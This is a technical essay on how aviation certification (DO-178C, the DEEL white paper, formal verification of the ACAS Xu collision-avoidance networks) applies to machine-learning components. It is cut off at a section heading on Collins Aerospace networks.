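# Auditability, verifiability and specifiability of machine-learning components in certification

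## How certification works and what the three properties mean

Certification is a procedure in which a third party confirms in writing that a product, process or service meets stated requirements. An airliner must be certified before it may carry passengers, and its software must be approved as part of that process. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) use a similar definition. They reviewed 217 papers and reported that, under that definition, no certification method yet existed for software built with machine learning.

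The obstacle lies in how such software comes about. Programmers of conventional software write down the rules that govern its behaviour. In machine learning an algorithm derives the rules from examples, and nobody writes them down. A component made this way (a learned component) may work very well and still leave an authority without the things it normally inspects. In 2021 a workgroup of mostly French companies and research institutes, part of a research programme called DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), published a list of properties that would help a learned component towards certification. Three of them concern the chain of evidence itself, and Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, define them roughly as follows:

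- Specifiability is the extent to which a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely.
- Verifiability is the ability to evaluate an implementation and determine whether it meets its requirements.
- Auditability is the extent to which someone independent can examine how the makers developed and verified the system.

Conventional airborne software is routinely auditable, verifiable and specifiable, and how its developers achieve this shows what the three properties require.

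### From hazard to assurance level

Engineers following ARP4754A, a recommended practice for developing aircraft systems, first list what the aircraft and its systems must do, before considering architecture or software. They then carry out a functional hazard assessment, which asks what would happen if each function failed and grades each failure by severity, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The severity, together with any protection the architecture offers, determines the function's development assurance level, from E (least strict) to A (strictest). LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* describes the same process in the newer edition, ARP4754B, where levels are then allocated to the underlying hardware and software.

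For hardware, the severity of a failure determines how often it may occur. In Delseny and colleagues' example, no single failure may cause the loss of a large transport aircraft's flight controls, and the loss may not occur more often than 10⁻⁹ times per hour. A failure rate makes little sense for software, because software does not wear out and a programming mistake produces the same wrong answer every time the input is the same. Aviation instead requires more rigorous software development when the possible outcome is worse, on the reasoning that stricter rules leave fewer mistakes.

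Those rules are in DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Holloway notes in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that compliance with the previous edition had been the main route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance in its 2017 guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D*, but applicants may propose another that is equally safe. An applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

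| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew hardly able to cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
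| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that someone other than the person who wrote an item must verify it, and that the records must show this separation. Level A, which covers potentially catastrophic functions, mostly adds independent checking to what level B requires for hazardous ones. It has only two more objectives in total, but twelve more that require independence.

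### An overspeed warning written as code

An invented example, simpler than any function on a real aircraft, is a warning that sounds when the aircraft flies too fast. We assume it is level A, so every check applies. The requirement is that the warning shall sound whenever the airspeed reading is valid and exceeds 340 knots, and at no other time. Before anyone writes code, someone has to confirm that 340 knots is the right threshold for this aircraft and that silence is the right response to an invalid reading. Checking that the requirement itself is right is called validation. It is followed later by verification, which checks that the software meets the requirement.

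The programmer needs one decision in the code, which sounds the warning if the reading is valid and the speed is above 340. A colleague who did not write that line compares it with the requirement.

Testers then derive tests from the requirement, not from the code. A valid reading of 341 knots must set off the warning, while a valid reading of 340 or an invalid reading of 341 must not. As these tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, a measurement known as structural coverage. Level A requires a demanding version called modified condition/decision coverage. Every decision must come out both ways, and the tests must show that each condition inside it can change the outcome on its own. The three tests do this, since changing only the speed from 341 to 340 changes the outcome, and so does changing only the validity.

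The team also keeps traces, which are documented links from the requirement to the line of code, the three tests and their results. Following these links forward shows that no requirement was forgotten, and following them backward shows that every line of code serves a requirement.

Coverage measurement and backward tracing can each catch dangerous behaviour that the tests miss. Suppose a programmer left in a debugging line that mutes the warning above 400 knots. All three tests still pass, since none of them goes above 341. But the coverage tool reports a decision that was never true, and the line can't be traced back to any requirement.

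### What the authority inspects

An authority reviews this work rather than repeating it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), written for the agency's staff, describe a review as some combination of reading documents, interviewing project staff, watching activities and sampling data. Reviewers rely mainly on sampling, in which they select a representative part of the record and judge the whole by it. For instance, they might follow one system requirement through the software requirement, design, source code and compiled code to the test and its result. A reviewer could trace this entire chain for the overspeed warning in a few minutes. Reviewers also look at structural coverage, timing analyses, and the records of quality assurance and configuration management, which show who changed what and which version is approved.

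An older edition, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), divided the inspection into four "stages of involvement". The planning review covers the plans and standards that will govern the project. The development review covers requirements, design and code, and the verification review covers the tests, their results and the coverage. The last stage is a final certification review. According to *SOI #4*, a guide from the verification tool supplier Rapita Systems, this final review focuses on whether the compliance evidence is complete and correct. The guide adds that every stage includes checks of configuration management and of proof that quality assurance was active throughout.

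The FAA has since loosened the scheme. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) dropped part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility, and the 2018 edition prescribes no fixed stages. How closely the FAA is involved now depends on factors including the software level, the product's complexity, the applicant's experience and the use of new technology. A learned component would presumably attract a good deal of attention as new technology. In Europe, the applicant should give EASA any of the standard's life-cycle data it requests.

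### The same warning learned from 10,000 examples

Suppose the same team instead builds the warning by supervised learning. They collect 10,000 moments from flight records, each with an airspeed, a validity flag and an altitude, and an experienced pilot labels each moment "warn" or "silent". They use 8,000 as training data and set aside 2,000 as a test set. Then they choose a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A very small neural network with three inputs, eight intermediate units and one output has 41 parameters. A training algorithm gradually changes these parameters so that the model's output agrees better with the 8,000 training labels. When the agreement is good enough, the team freezes the parameters and runs the model on the test set to estimate how well it generalises, meaning how well it does on inputs it was not trained on.

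Nobody would learn a rule this short in practice. Because the right answer is known, though, it is easy to see what goes missing.

The first thing lost is the written requirement, since the figure of 340 knots no longer appears anywhere. Suppose the fastest moment labelled "silent" was at 338 knots and the slowest labelled "warn" was at 343. Any threshold between those speeds fits all 10,000 examples, and the training algorithm will settle on one for reasons unrelated to the aircraft. Altitude is a worse problem. If every overspeed in the records happened during a descent below 20,000 feet, the examples don't show what the warning should do at 35,000 feet. The written requirement applied at every altitude because it didn't mention altitude. But every example was recorded at a particular altitude, so the network may well fail to warn at cruise.

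Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset becomes part of the specification and should meet the same requirements as any other specification item, such as correctness, completeness and consistency. These are much harder to meet for 10,000 rows than for one sentence. The overspeed case is a favorable example because a sentence exists to compare the rows with. Often no such sentence exists for the tasks where engineers really want machine learning. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, point out that no text or model can define all the ways a runway may look under different sensors, weather and light, so developers use millions of images instead. Delseny and colleagues make the same point about the word "pedestrian".

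Vidot and colleagues locate the break in traceability between the requirements and the learned parameters. No single one of the 41 parameters implements "exceeds 340 knots"; at most, all of them do together. Tracing backward fails too. A reviewer can ask why a line of code is there, but the only explanation for a parameter of −0.73 is that training produced that value. The code that multiplies the inputs by the parameters and adds up the results can still be traced to a design document, and ordinary tests can show that it computes the formula correctly, without overflow or rounding problems. This evidence shows that the aircraft runs the model the team trained, but not that the model warns at the right speed.

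Structural coverage is still easy to measure for the network, but it is no longer informative. The network executes the same multiplications at 120 knots as at 400. Two test inputs, one that sets off the warning and one that does not, will normally run every line and take every decision both ways. A network with random numbers in place of the 41 trained parameters could also reach full coverage. Coverage was informative for the coded version because the program's branches determined its behaviour, so an unvisited branch meant an unexamined behaviour. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters instead, and Delseny and colleagues argue that covering each parameter would not help either, since what counts is their combined effect. Neither of the checks that caught the forgotten debugging line above 400 knots can therefore catch the muted warning at 35,000 feet, which is just as dangerous.

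Testing on held-out examples does not fill the gap. If the network gets all 2,000 right, and the examples are independent draws from the conditions of real flight, the result supports, at 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below about 0.15 per cent, or one wrong answer in about 670. The requirement says "whenever", which allows no errors. The held-out examples also come from the same records as the training data, so they contain no overspeed at high altitude and do not test that case.

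In conventional software, an error means that somebody made a mistake, and the system of levels exists to reduce mistakes. A learned component will sometimes be wrong even if everyone did their job. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: the chosen kind of formula may be unable to reproduce the true rule exactly, the training data are only a sample, and the training algorithm may stop short of the best parameters available. They argue that software standards address only systematic mistakes, and so do not fit a component whose errors are partly statistical.

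Machine learning disrupts only part of the last step, review. An inspector can still read the plans, interview the staff and check which version of the data the team used. But the most important part of review at level A is for one person to read what another wrote, and no person wrote the parameters. An independent reviewer can look at 41 numbers, or at many millions in a realistic network, and still be unable to judge whether they are right.

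### How DEEL arrived at its list

The DEEL workgroup began in April 2019 and brought together certification specialists, safety engineers and machine-learning researchers from companies such as Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, counts 48 sessions in which members taught each other the basics of their professions. The group also meant to supply material to the committee that drafts aviation's rules for machine-learning components.

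It considered only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, after which the model stays frozen. It excluded cybersecurity and systems that keep learning in operation or learn by trial and error, but it covered all levels of criticality, including the highest. Freezing the model is important because an approval applies to a particular version, and a component that changed itself in flight would no longer be the one the authority approved.

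The group wanted to determine which properties a system with learned parts should have to be certified. At first it tried to trace how each design choice, such as the initial parameter values, affects the safety of the whole system. This proved intractable because training is too opaque and complex, so the group settled for intermediate properties. The white paper lists eight: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. Pagetti's slides list eleven, with provability, monitorability and repeatability as separate entries. The group regards the properties, taken together, as necessary but not sufficient.

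The group also considered the objection that aviation already certifies parts whose behaviour depends on data, or whose insides nobody can fully examine. It argued convincingly that neither practice transfers easily to learned components. A Kalman filter, the algorithm that estimates an aircraft's position from noisy sensors, depends heavily on measured data, and authorities accept it. But it has few inputs and contains a physical model of the thing it tracks, and a dedicated standard specifies the type and number of tests. Following that precedent for learned components would mean writing a new standard for every function. Commercial processors are close to black boxes, but authorities trust them because they execute a strictly defined set of instructions and millions of units have run for years in many kinds of devices, with fewer and fewer new faults discovered. A network trained for one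 task on one aircraft has no such history.

The white paper devotes a chapter to each of seven main challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. Auditability has no chapter, though it is mentioned again as something that could be checked on a trained model, and the white paper notes that the remaining properties can often be linked to one of the seven challenges. For specifiability, the white paper sets out open problems, such as how to identify behaviour that training added and when to stop revising the specification. It defines auditability in one line and lists no such problems, so which records an outsider needs and who counts as independent remain open questions.

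The properties can enter a certification scheme in two ways. In process-based certification, which covers most current standards including DO-178C, a product complies if its developers carried out and documented the prescribed steps. They demonstrate each property at the matching step: specifiability when they write requirements, and verifiability when they test. In property-based certification, the applicant shows that the finished product has a fixed set of properties, however it was developed. The FAA's Overarching Properties are an attempt at this. Property-based certification seems better suited to learned components, for which several of the prescribed steps no longer make sense, but someone must first prove that the chosen properties cover everything certification is meant to ensure. Delseny and colleagues saw no consensus on such a set, and they expect the two approaches to be combined.

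### Proof, test and the order of dependence

The white paper splits verifiability into provability and testability. Provability is the extent to which mathematics can guarantee a set of properties of the algorithm, either before or after training. Before training, the designers build the property in. For example, they could choose a form of network whose output can never fall as airspeed rises, whatever values the parameters take. This would rule out the overspeed warning going silent above 400 knots. After training, an analyst tries to prove that the frozen network has a property, such as that it warns for every valid reading between 345 and 450 knots at every altitude up to 45,000 feet. A successful proof covers all the values in that range, which no number of tests could do. The main difficulty of proof after training is network size, because the methods available in 2021 worked on small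 networks but not on the large ones in common use.

Vidot and colleagues also count statistical guarantees as a form of provability. A typical one has the form Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, where r is the true error rate over all possible inputs, r̂ is the error rate measured on the training sample, and ε is a margin that depends on the complexity of the model, the number of examples and the accepted risk δ that the bound is wrong. This bound limits the model's average error rate but doesn't guarantee a correct output for any particular input. The warning could therefore satisfy it and still fail in every high-altitude overspeed, if these are rare.

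Testability is the extent to which tests can verify the properties. Conventional testers save effort by grouping inputs into classes that the program treats alike. For the coded warning, one valid reading below the limit can represent all the others, and testers can confirm this by reading the code. Nobody knows where such classes begin and end in a network, so a correct answer at 200 knots doesn't guarantee one at 201. Testers also need an oracle, a source of correct answers to compare with. The written requirement serves as the oracle for overspeed. For a camera image, the obvious automatic oracle would be another learned component. Simulated images come with known answers, but someone has to show that the simulation resembles the real world.

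Proofs and tests both require a specification. A proof shows that a component has a stated property, and a test compares its output with an expected result, so verification cannot cover behavior that the specification omits. A partial specification still allows some verification. One can verify that the warning stays silent at every speed below 200 knots even if nobody has decided what should happen at 341 knots. Specifiability therefore comes in degrees, and verifiability applies to each requirement separately, so a component can be provably correct on a few requirements while the rest of its behavior remains unexamined.

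Auditability requires a record from which an outsider can learn what the requirements were and how the team checked them. Suppose the team deletes the 8,000 training examples after freezing the network. The test results and any proof remain valid, but outsiders can no longer find out why the warning comes at 343 knots, or whether the pilot who labelled the data was careless. An auditor may learn from a complete record that the specification was poor and the tests were inadequate, but auditability does not by itself make the system safer.

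Delseny and colleagues suggest that if a formal proof fully demonstrates the top-level requirements at the end, developers may be able to relax some of the intermediate steps, and that weak final verification calls for more effort in those steps. Relying on a final proof is realistic for the overspeed warning because its top-level requirement is one precise sentence, but a requirement that nobody can state precisely cannot be formally proved.

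### Explainability and robustness

Explainability is one of two other properties on the list that are easy to confuse with these three. It is the extent to which people can understand a model's behaviour. Vidot and colleagues observe that conventional software never needed it as a separate property, because requirements and traces already account for every line of code. Explainability can help an audit, and some models provide it with little extra work. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of explicit comparisons, which can be read as a list of detailed requirements. But explaining a model's behaviour doesn't verify that it is correct. A graph of the network's output against airspeed would show clearly that the warning comes at 343 knots, but that would still be the wrong speed. Verification doesn't require an explanation either, since a proof can hold for a network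 that nobody understands.

The white paper uses robustness in two senses. Global robustness is the ability to perform the intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs. Local robustness is the extent to which similar inputs get equivalent responses; in the strict version, any two inputs within some distance δ of each other must receive the same label. Researchers have worked hard on local robustness, partly because they can define it without knowing what the system is for. For the same reason, it cannot replace a requirement. The overspeed warning must change its output between 340 and 341 knots, which would violate strict local robustness, whereas a warning that never sounded would satisfy it for all inputs.

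## A collision-avoidance network that replaces a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the system advises the unmanned aircraft whether to turn, which way and how sharply. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process instead of writing rules for this advice. In the model, each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities and penalties. An optimisation algorithm computed a score for every action in every situation, producing a table of hundreds of gigabytes.

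In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted to make this table fit on an aircraft. Seven variables describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to one's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The five possible pieces of advice are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. After the designers reduced the table by a factor of 180, it still had 120 million grid points with five scores each. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics probably have less than 120 megabytes available, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

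A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters reproduced the table fairly well in 2.4 megabytes, but took fifty times as long as a lookup. The researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous pieces of advice. Each small network takes the other five variables as inputs and gives five scores as outputs. It has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters. Together the 45 networks need about as much memory as the large one and run slightly faster than the table. (The versions that most verification research uses have 300 hidden units each instead of 270.)

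Machine learning serves only to compress the table here. In the slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of the aerospace company Collins lists ACAS Xu among the applications that could do without machine learning but use it to save memory or computing time. He thinks developers may be able to show that a network has no unintended behaviour in such simple cases.

### What the table settles and what it leaves open

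The table is a very good starting point for specifiability because it gives an answer at every grid point, including the rare and dangerous ones. The ACAS Xu networks learn from the entire table, whereas the overspeed network learned only from moments that happened to be in the flight records. Verifying the networks at the grid points takes no special mathematics. One evaluation of the large network takes about 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, so evaluating it at all 120 million points would take about 20 hours.

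Julian and colleagues compared the large network with the table and found that their preferred advice differed at 2.02 per cent of the points, or about 2.4 million of them. The network therefore fails if it is required to agree with the table everywhere. Someone then has to decide how much disagreement is tolerable, and the table can't be used to set that limit.

Average agreement between the networks and the table is a poor guide, because disagreements are not spread evenly. Where the table called for a turn, the network trained with the researchers' preferred method gave the same advice only 90 to 94 per cent of the time. Some disagreements are improvements, though. In one simulated encounter, the networks raised the alert seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near mid-air collision. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with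 the final set of small networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The difference of about 21 encounters could easily be chance, but the result suggests that the networks were no more dangerous overall. They reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1 per cent of encounters, compared with 2.7 per cent for the table.

The table also did not fully describe what the networks had to do. During flight, the system adjusts the table's scores, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early. An earlier set of networks matched the table's advice well but reversed turns in 4.35 per cent of encounters, because training had raised the best score too far above the others for these adjustments to work properly. The researchers had to retrain the networks to account for the adjustments. ACAS Xu also averages the scores over several possible intruder positions because its sensors are imprecise, so two systems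 that prefer the same advice at every grid point can still disagree after averaging. A full requirement would have to limit the error in the scores as well as in the advice.

The table also leaves open what is correct between its grid points. Each small network covers about 2.7 million points in five dimensions, equivalent to only 19 values per input. The original system uses the nearest grid point. Developers could adopt this rule as a complete requirement, but the required scores would then jump abruptly halfway between points only because the table is coarse. A network's scores change continuously, and Julian and colleagues credit this smoother interpolation for the networks' better results in some encounters. Developers who prefer the smooth version need another way to specify what is correct between the points.

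### How a proof covers every input

A proof can cover all the values between two grid points because it works with ranges instead of single values. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, starts with a range for each input, computes each neuron's range layer by layer, and compares the final range with the requirement.

The networks in question use a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Take a network with one input x and two such neurons:

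- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. It is true, because y is simply x without its sign and so never exceeds 1. The interval calculation goes as follows:

1. x lies in [−1, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 1].
2. −x also lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1].
3. y is the sum of the two, so it lies in [0 + 0, 1 + 1] = [0, 2].

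The upper limit of 2 is above 1.5, so the calculation does not prove the requirement. The third step causes this by adding the maxima of h₁ and h₂ as if they could occur together, although h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1 and h₂ reaches 1 only when x is −1.

Interval arithmetic is nonetheless sound, meaning it never proves anything false. The true outputs always lie inside the computed range, so an upper limit of 1.4 would have been enough for a proof. But the method is not complete, because it can fail to prove something true. If the tool reports "not proved", the applicant doesn't know whether the network is unsafe or the method is too crude.

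Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If x lies in [0, 1], h₂ is zero and y lies in [0, 1]. If x lies in [−1, 0], h₁ is zero and y again lies in [0, 1]. Both halves meet the requirement, so the whole range does. Within each half, every neuron is either always on or always off, so the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyse exactly. However, each neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

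### Reluplex and the ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed an algorithm that avoids most of these cases. It searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated range for which the network breaks the requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement holds. (Their running example resembles the little network above. They describe its output as equal to its input, but the equations they print give the input's absolute value.)

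Reluplex represents every neuron by two variables, its value before and after ReLU. The weights become linear equations between these variables, and the input range and the violation become limits on them. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, then looks for values that satisfy the equations and limits while ignoring the ReLU rule. Reluplex next repairs the neurons whose two values break the rule, one at a time, which may change other values and require more repairs. It splits a neuron into an "on" and an "off" case only after five attempts to repair it. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often shows that a neuron can only be on or only be off. Katz and colleagues often found that only about a tenth of the neurons had to be split.

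They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their proof turns a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise, and a single ReLU neuron can compute it. The outputs for n clauses add up to n exactly when all the clauses hold. A fast method for checking whether a network can produce a given output would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. This is a worst-case result, and the networks people train may be much easier to check.

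The researchers wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. They applied some to nearly all of the networks and others to only one.

| Property | Networks tested | Outcome | Hours for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
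| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
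| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder, in a narrower range of situations: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

This was a big advance over earlier dedicated tools, which had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex also answered eight simpler questions about the ACAS Xu networks in under two minutes each. The best general-purpose solver, given up to four hours for each question, answered three.

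The researchers treated the two false properties differently. The counterexample to property 8 exposed an input where the network disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they concluded that the 35 networks were behaving acceptably. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat the previous advice, so if that was a turn, "clear of conflict" may get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. In certification terms, verification failed and the team then decided that the requirement had been wrong. That may well be the right decision, but an authority would want to know who made it and on what grounds, because a team could drop any requirement that its network failed to meet.

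The proved properties also cover less than their descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies to intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with each aircraft flying towards the other at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn at that point would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet, so the advice hardly matters. All ten properties concern a single piece of advice, not what happens if the aircraft follows the advice for a minute. Katz and colleagues did not show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions, and left that to future work.

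### What solvers can do now

The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test for verification tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools on 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each combination. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47, including the five cases on which Reluplex had timed out. The best tools now use graphics processors to quickly estimate each neuron's range, and split the problem into smaller cases where the estimates are too loose.

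Proof is no longer the bottleneck for properties of this kind on networks the size of ACAS Xu's, which have about 13,000 parameters by the competition's count. It still is for larger networks. The best tool settled 38 of 60 cases on a set of image classifiers chosen partly because they are hard to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases across all the main benchmarks, but many of those cases concern only local robustness around a single image.

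An authority that accepts a proof also has to trust the tool that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The number ranged from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an unfinished tool with a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Three tools gave incorrect answers on the ACAS Xu networks. A false "proved" is discovered mainly when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some benchmarks include hidden counterexamples or problems with known answers to catch such errors. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each tool to output its proof in a form that others can check.

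That would improve auditability, because an outsider could check the proof without understanding or trusting the tool. This matters more now that AI writes some of the tools. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. It came second overall and gave no incorrect answers in the main track, but an auditor could hardly assume that its developers had thought through every line.

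In another respect, ACAS Xu is already unusually auditable. Anyone can download the research networks and the properties, and several teams that had no part in their development have reached the same 186 verdicts. An auditor would seldom find this much independent checking of a real product. But the checking covers only those ten properties, and the networks are prototypes, not a version submitted for approval.

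### Real numbers and the program that flies

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The aircraft's computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds after every operation, so the program can violate a requirement that was proved for the formula.

In an extreme example, a network has one neuron, h = max(0, x + 16,777,216), and its output is y = h − 16,777,216. The requirement is that y is greater than zero for every x from 0.1 to 1. Over the real numbers, y equals x in this range, so the requirement holds. But in the common 32-bit floating-point format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the computer rounds x + 16,777,216 back to 16,777,216 and y is zero. The program therefore breaks the requirement for every input in the range, even though the proof over the real numbers is correct.

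Trained networks rarely have such lopsided numbers, and their rounding errors are normally tiny. But even a tiny error can change the advice when the two best scores are almost equal, and Julian and colleagues note that the difference is small for many situations in the ACAS Xu table.

The verifier rounds its numbers too. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Delseny and colleagues mention floating-point effects as a concern but leave implementation issues outside their white paper.

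The competition has had to deal with this problem. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that satisfied the stated conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input range, and the organisers run it through the network on one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. For inputs very close to the boundary, the verdict can still depend on details such as the order in which the computer adds numbers.

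A developer can close the gap by proving the requirement with a margin, for instance that the best score exceeds the next by more than the largest rounding error the aircraft's computer could produce. Alternatively, the developer can test the finished program on the actual hardware, which avoids the problem entirely but works only if the possible inputs are few enough to test them all.

### Keeping part of the table

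Developers could make the set of possible inputs to the ACAS Xu networks finite by rounding every input to a value from the training data, one of the techniques Cofer lists for simple networks. If the system moved each sensor reading to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network, the network would only ever receive 120 million different inputs. The team could test them all and would not need to prove anything about the network's behavior between grid points. However, the system would lose the smooth interpolation that seemed to make the networks better than the table in some encounters.

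Rounding the inputs does not remove the disagreements at the grid points. To handle those, researchers have proposed a hybrid design called the Safety Net, which uses the network wherever the developers have shown that it agrees with the table and a stored part of the table everywhere else. According to Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, this design saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct, which a network alone cannot do.

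The design seems practical by a rough calculation. If the large network disagrees with the table at 2.4 million points, and each exception takes 24 bytes for five scores and an index, the exceptions need about 58 megabytes. That is far more than the network itself needs but less than the 120 megabytes available. A limit on the error in the scores would add exceptions.

The design also makes an incomplete proof method less of a problem. When a tool times out or its ranges are too loose, the developers can store that part of the table without finding out whether the network is really wrong there, though this uses more memory. The code that switches between network and table is conventional software, which they can trace to a requirement and test under the existing rules. They also don't have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, because the aircraft never acts on advice that differs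 from the table's.

The fallback guarantees agreement with the table but does not show that the table is right. The optimisation algorithm computed the table from a model of encounters, and the fallback preserves any errors caused by mistakes in that model.

### Where the network is meant to work

Every proof and table entry applies to a limited range of inputs. Property 7, the widest of the ten, covers intruders up to 60,760 feet away and speeds of the unmanned aircraft from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, so the proof would not apply to a small drone flying at 60 feet per second. Someone has to write down the network's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, and make sure the aircraft does not rely on the network outside them.

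EASA expects developers to define such a domain but does not prescribe how. In the published version of their paper, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which developers first describe how people will use the system and the conditions in which the whole system will operate. Developers then break the system down into functions and derive a more detailed domain for the learned component. This domain is a table with a row for each attribute, such as a speed or a distance. According to the preprint, each row gives the permitted or excluded values, how often the different values are expected to occur and, where possible, the sensor that supplies them.

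Any statistical estimate of the error rate depends on the expected frequencies, but a proof does not, because it covers rare and common inputs alike. The method also assumes that attributes missing from the table have no effect on the system, and developers must check this assumption separately.

When applied to pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that also uses neural networks for compression, the method produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts for the same use. The added detail gives reviewers more to check, but it doesn't establish that the domain is complete. Developers still depend on experts to notice what is missing.

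### A network with no table behind it

The table does much to make ACAS Xu tractable, as a comparison with another collision-avoidance network shows. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev examined a Boeing network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, with no table of correct answers. They used Marabou, a later verification tool from some of the people behind Reluplex. According to Cofer's slides, they confirmed that the network always turns its aircraft away from the intruder when the two are flying in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart, but they also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

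Certification is meant to exclude unintended behaviour like this. Formal verification found it, but only after the analysts had thought of the property to check. With ACAS Xu, a team can compare the network with the table at every grid point and find disagreements that nobody suspected. The Boeing network had no such table, so dangerous behaviour could remain in any situation for which nobody wrote a property.

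A table fallback is impossible here too, but the slides also describe a demonstration with a different kind of backup. A neural network and a conventional planner each propose a way around the intruder, and a monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and chooses between the two plans. The team also tested the system with a deliberately defective network. This design requires no proof about the network, but the monitor and the conventional planner must be good enough to keep the aircraft safe whenever the network is wrong.

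## Two small networks put before aviation authorities

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, has presented two of its networks to aviation authorities. One suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, and Collins and the FAA have agreed on what evidence would make it acceptable. The other estimates how long a bearing will last, and Collins and EASA studied how much engineers can prove about its behaviour.

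### An altitude suggestion at level D

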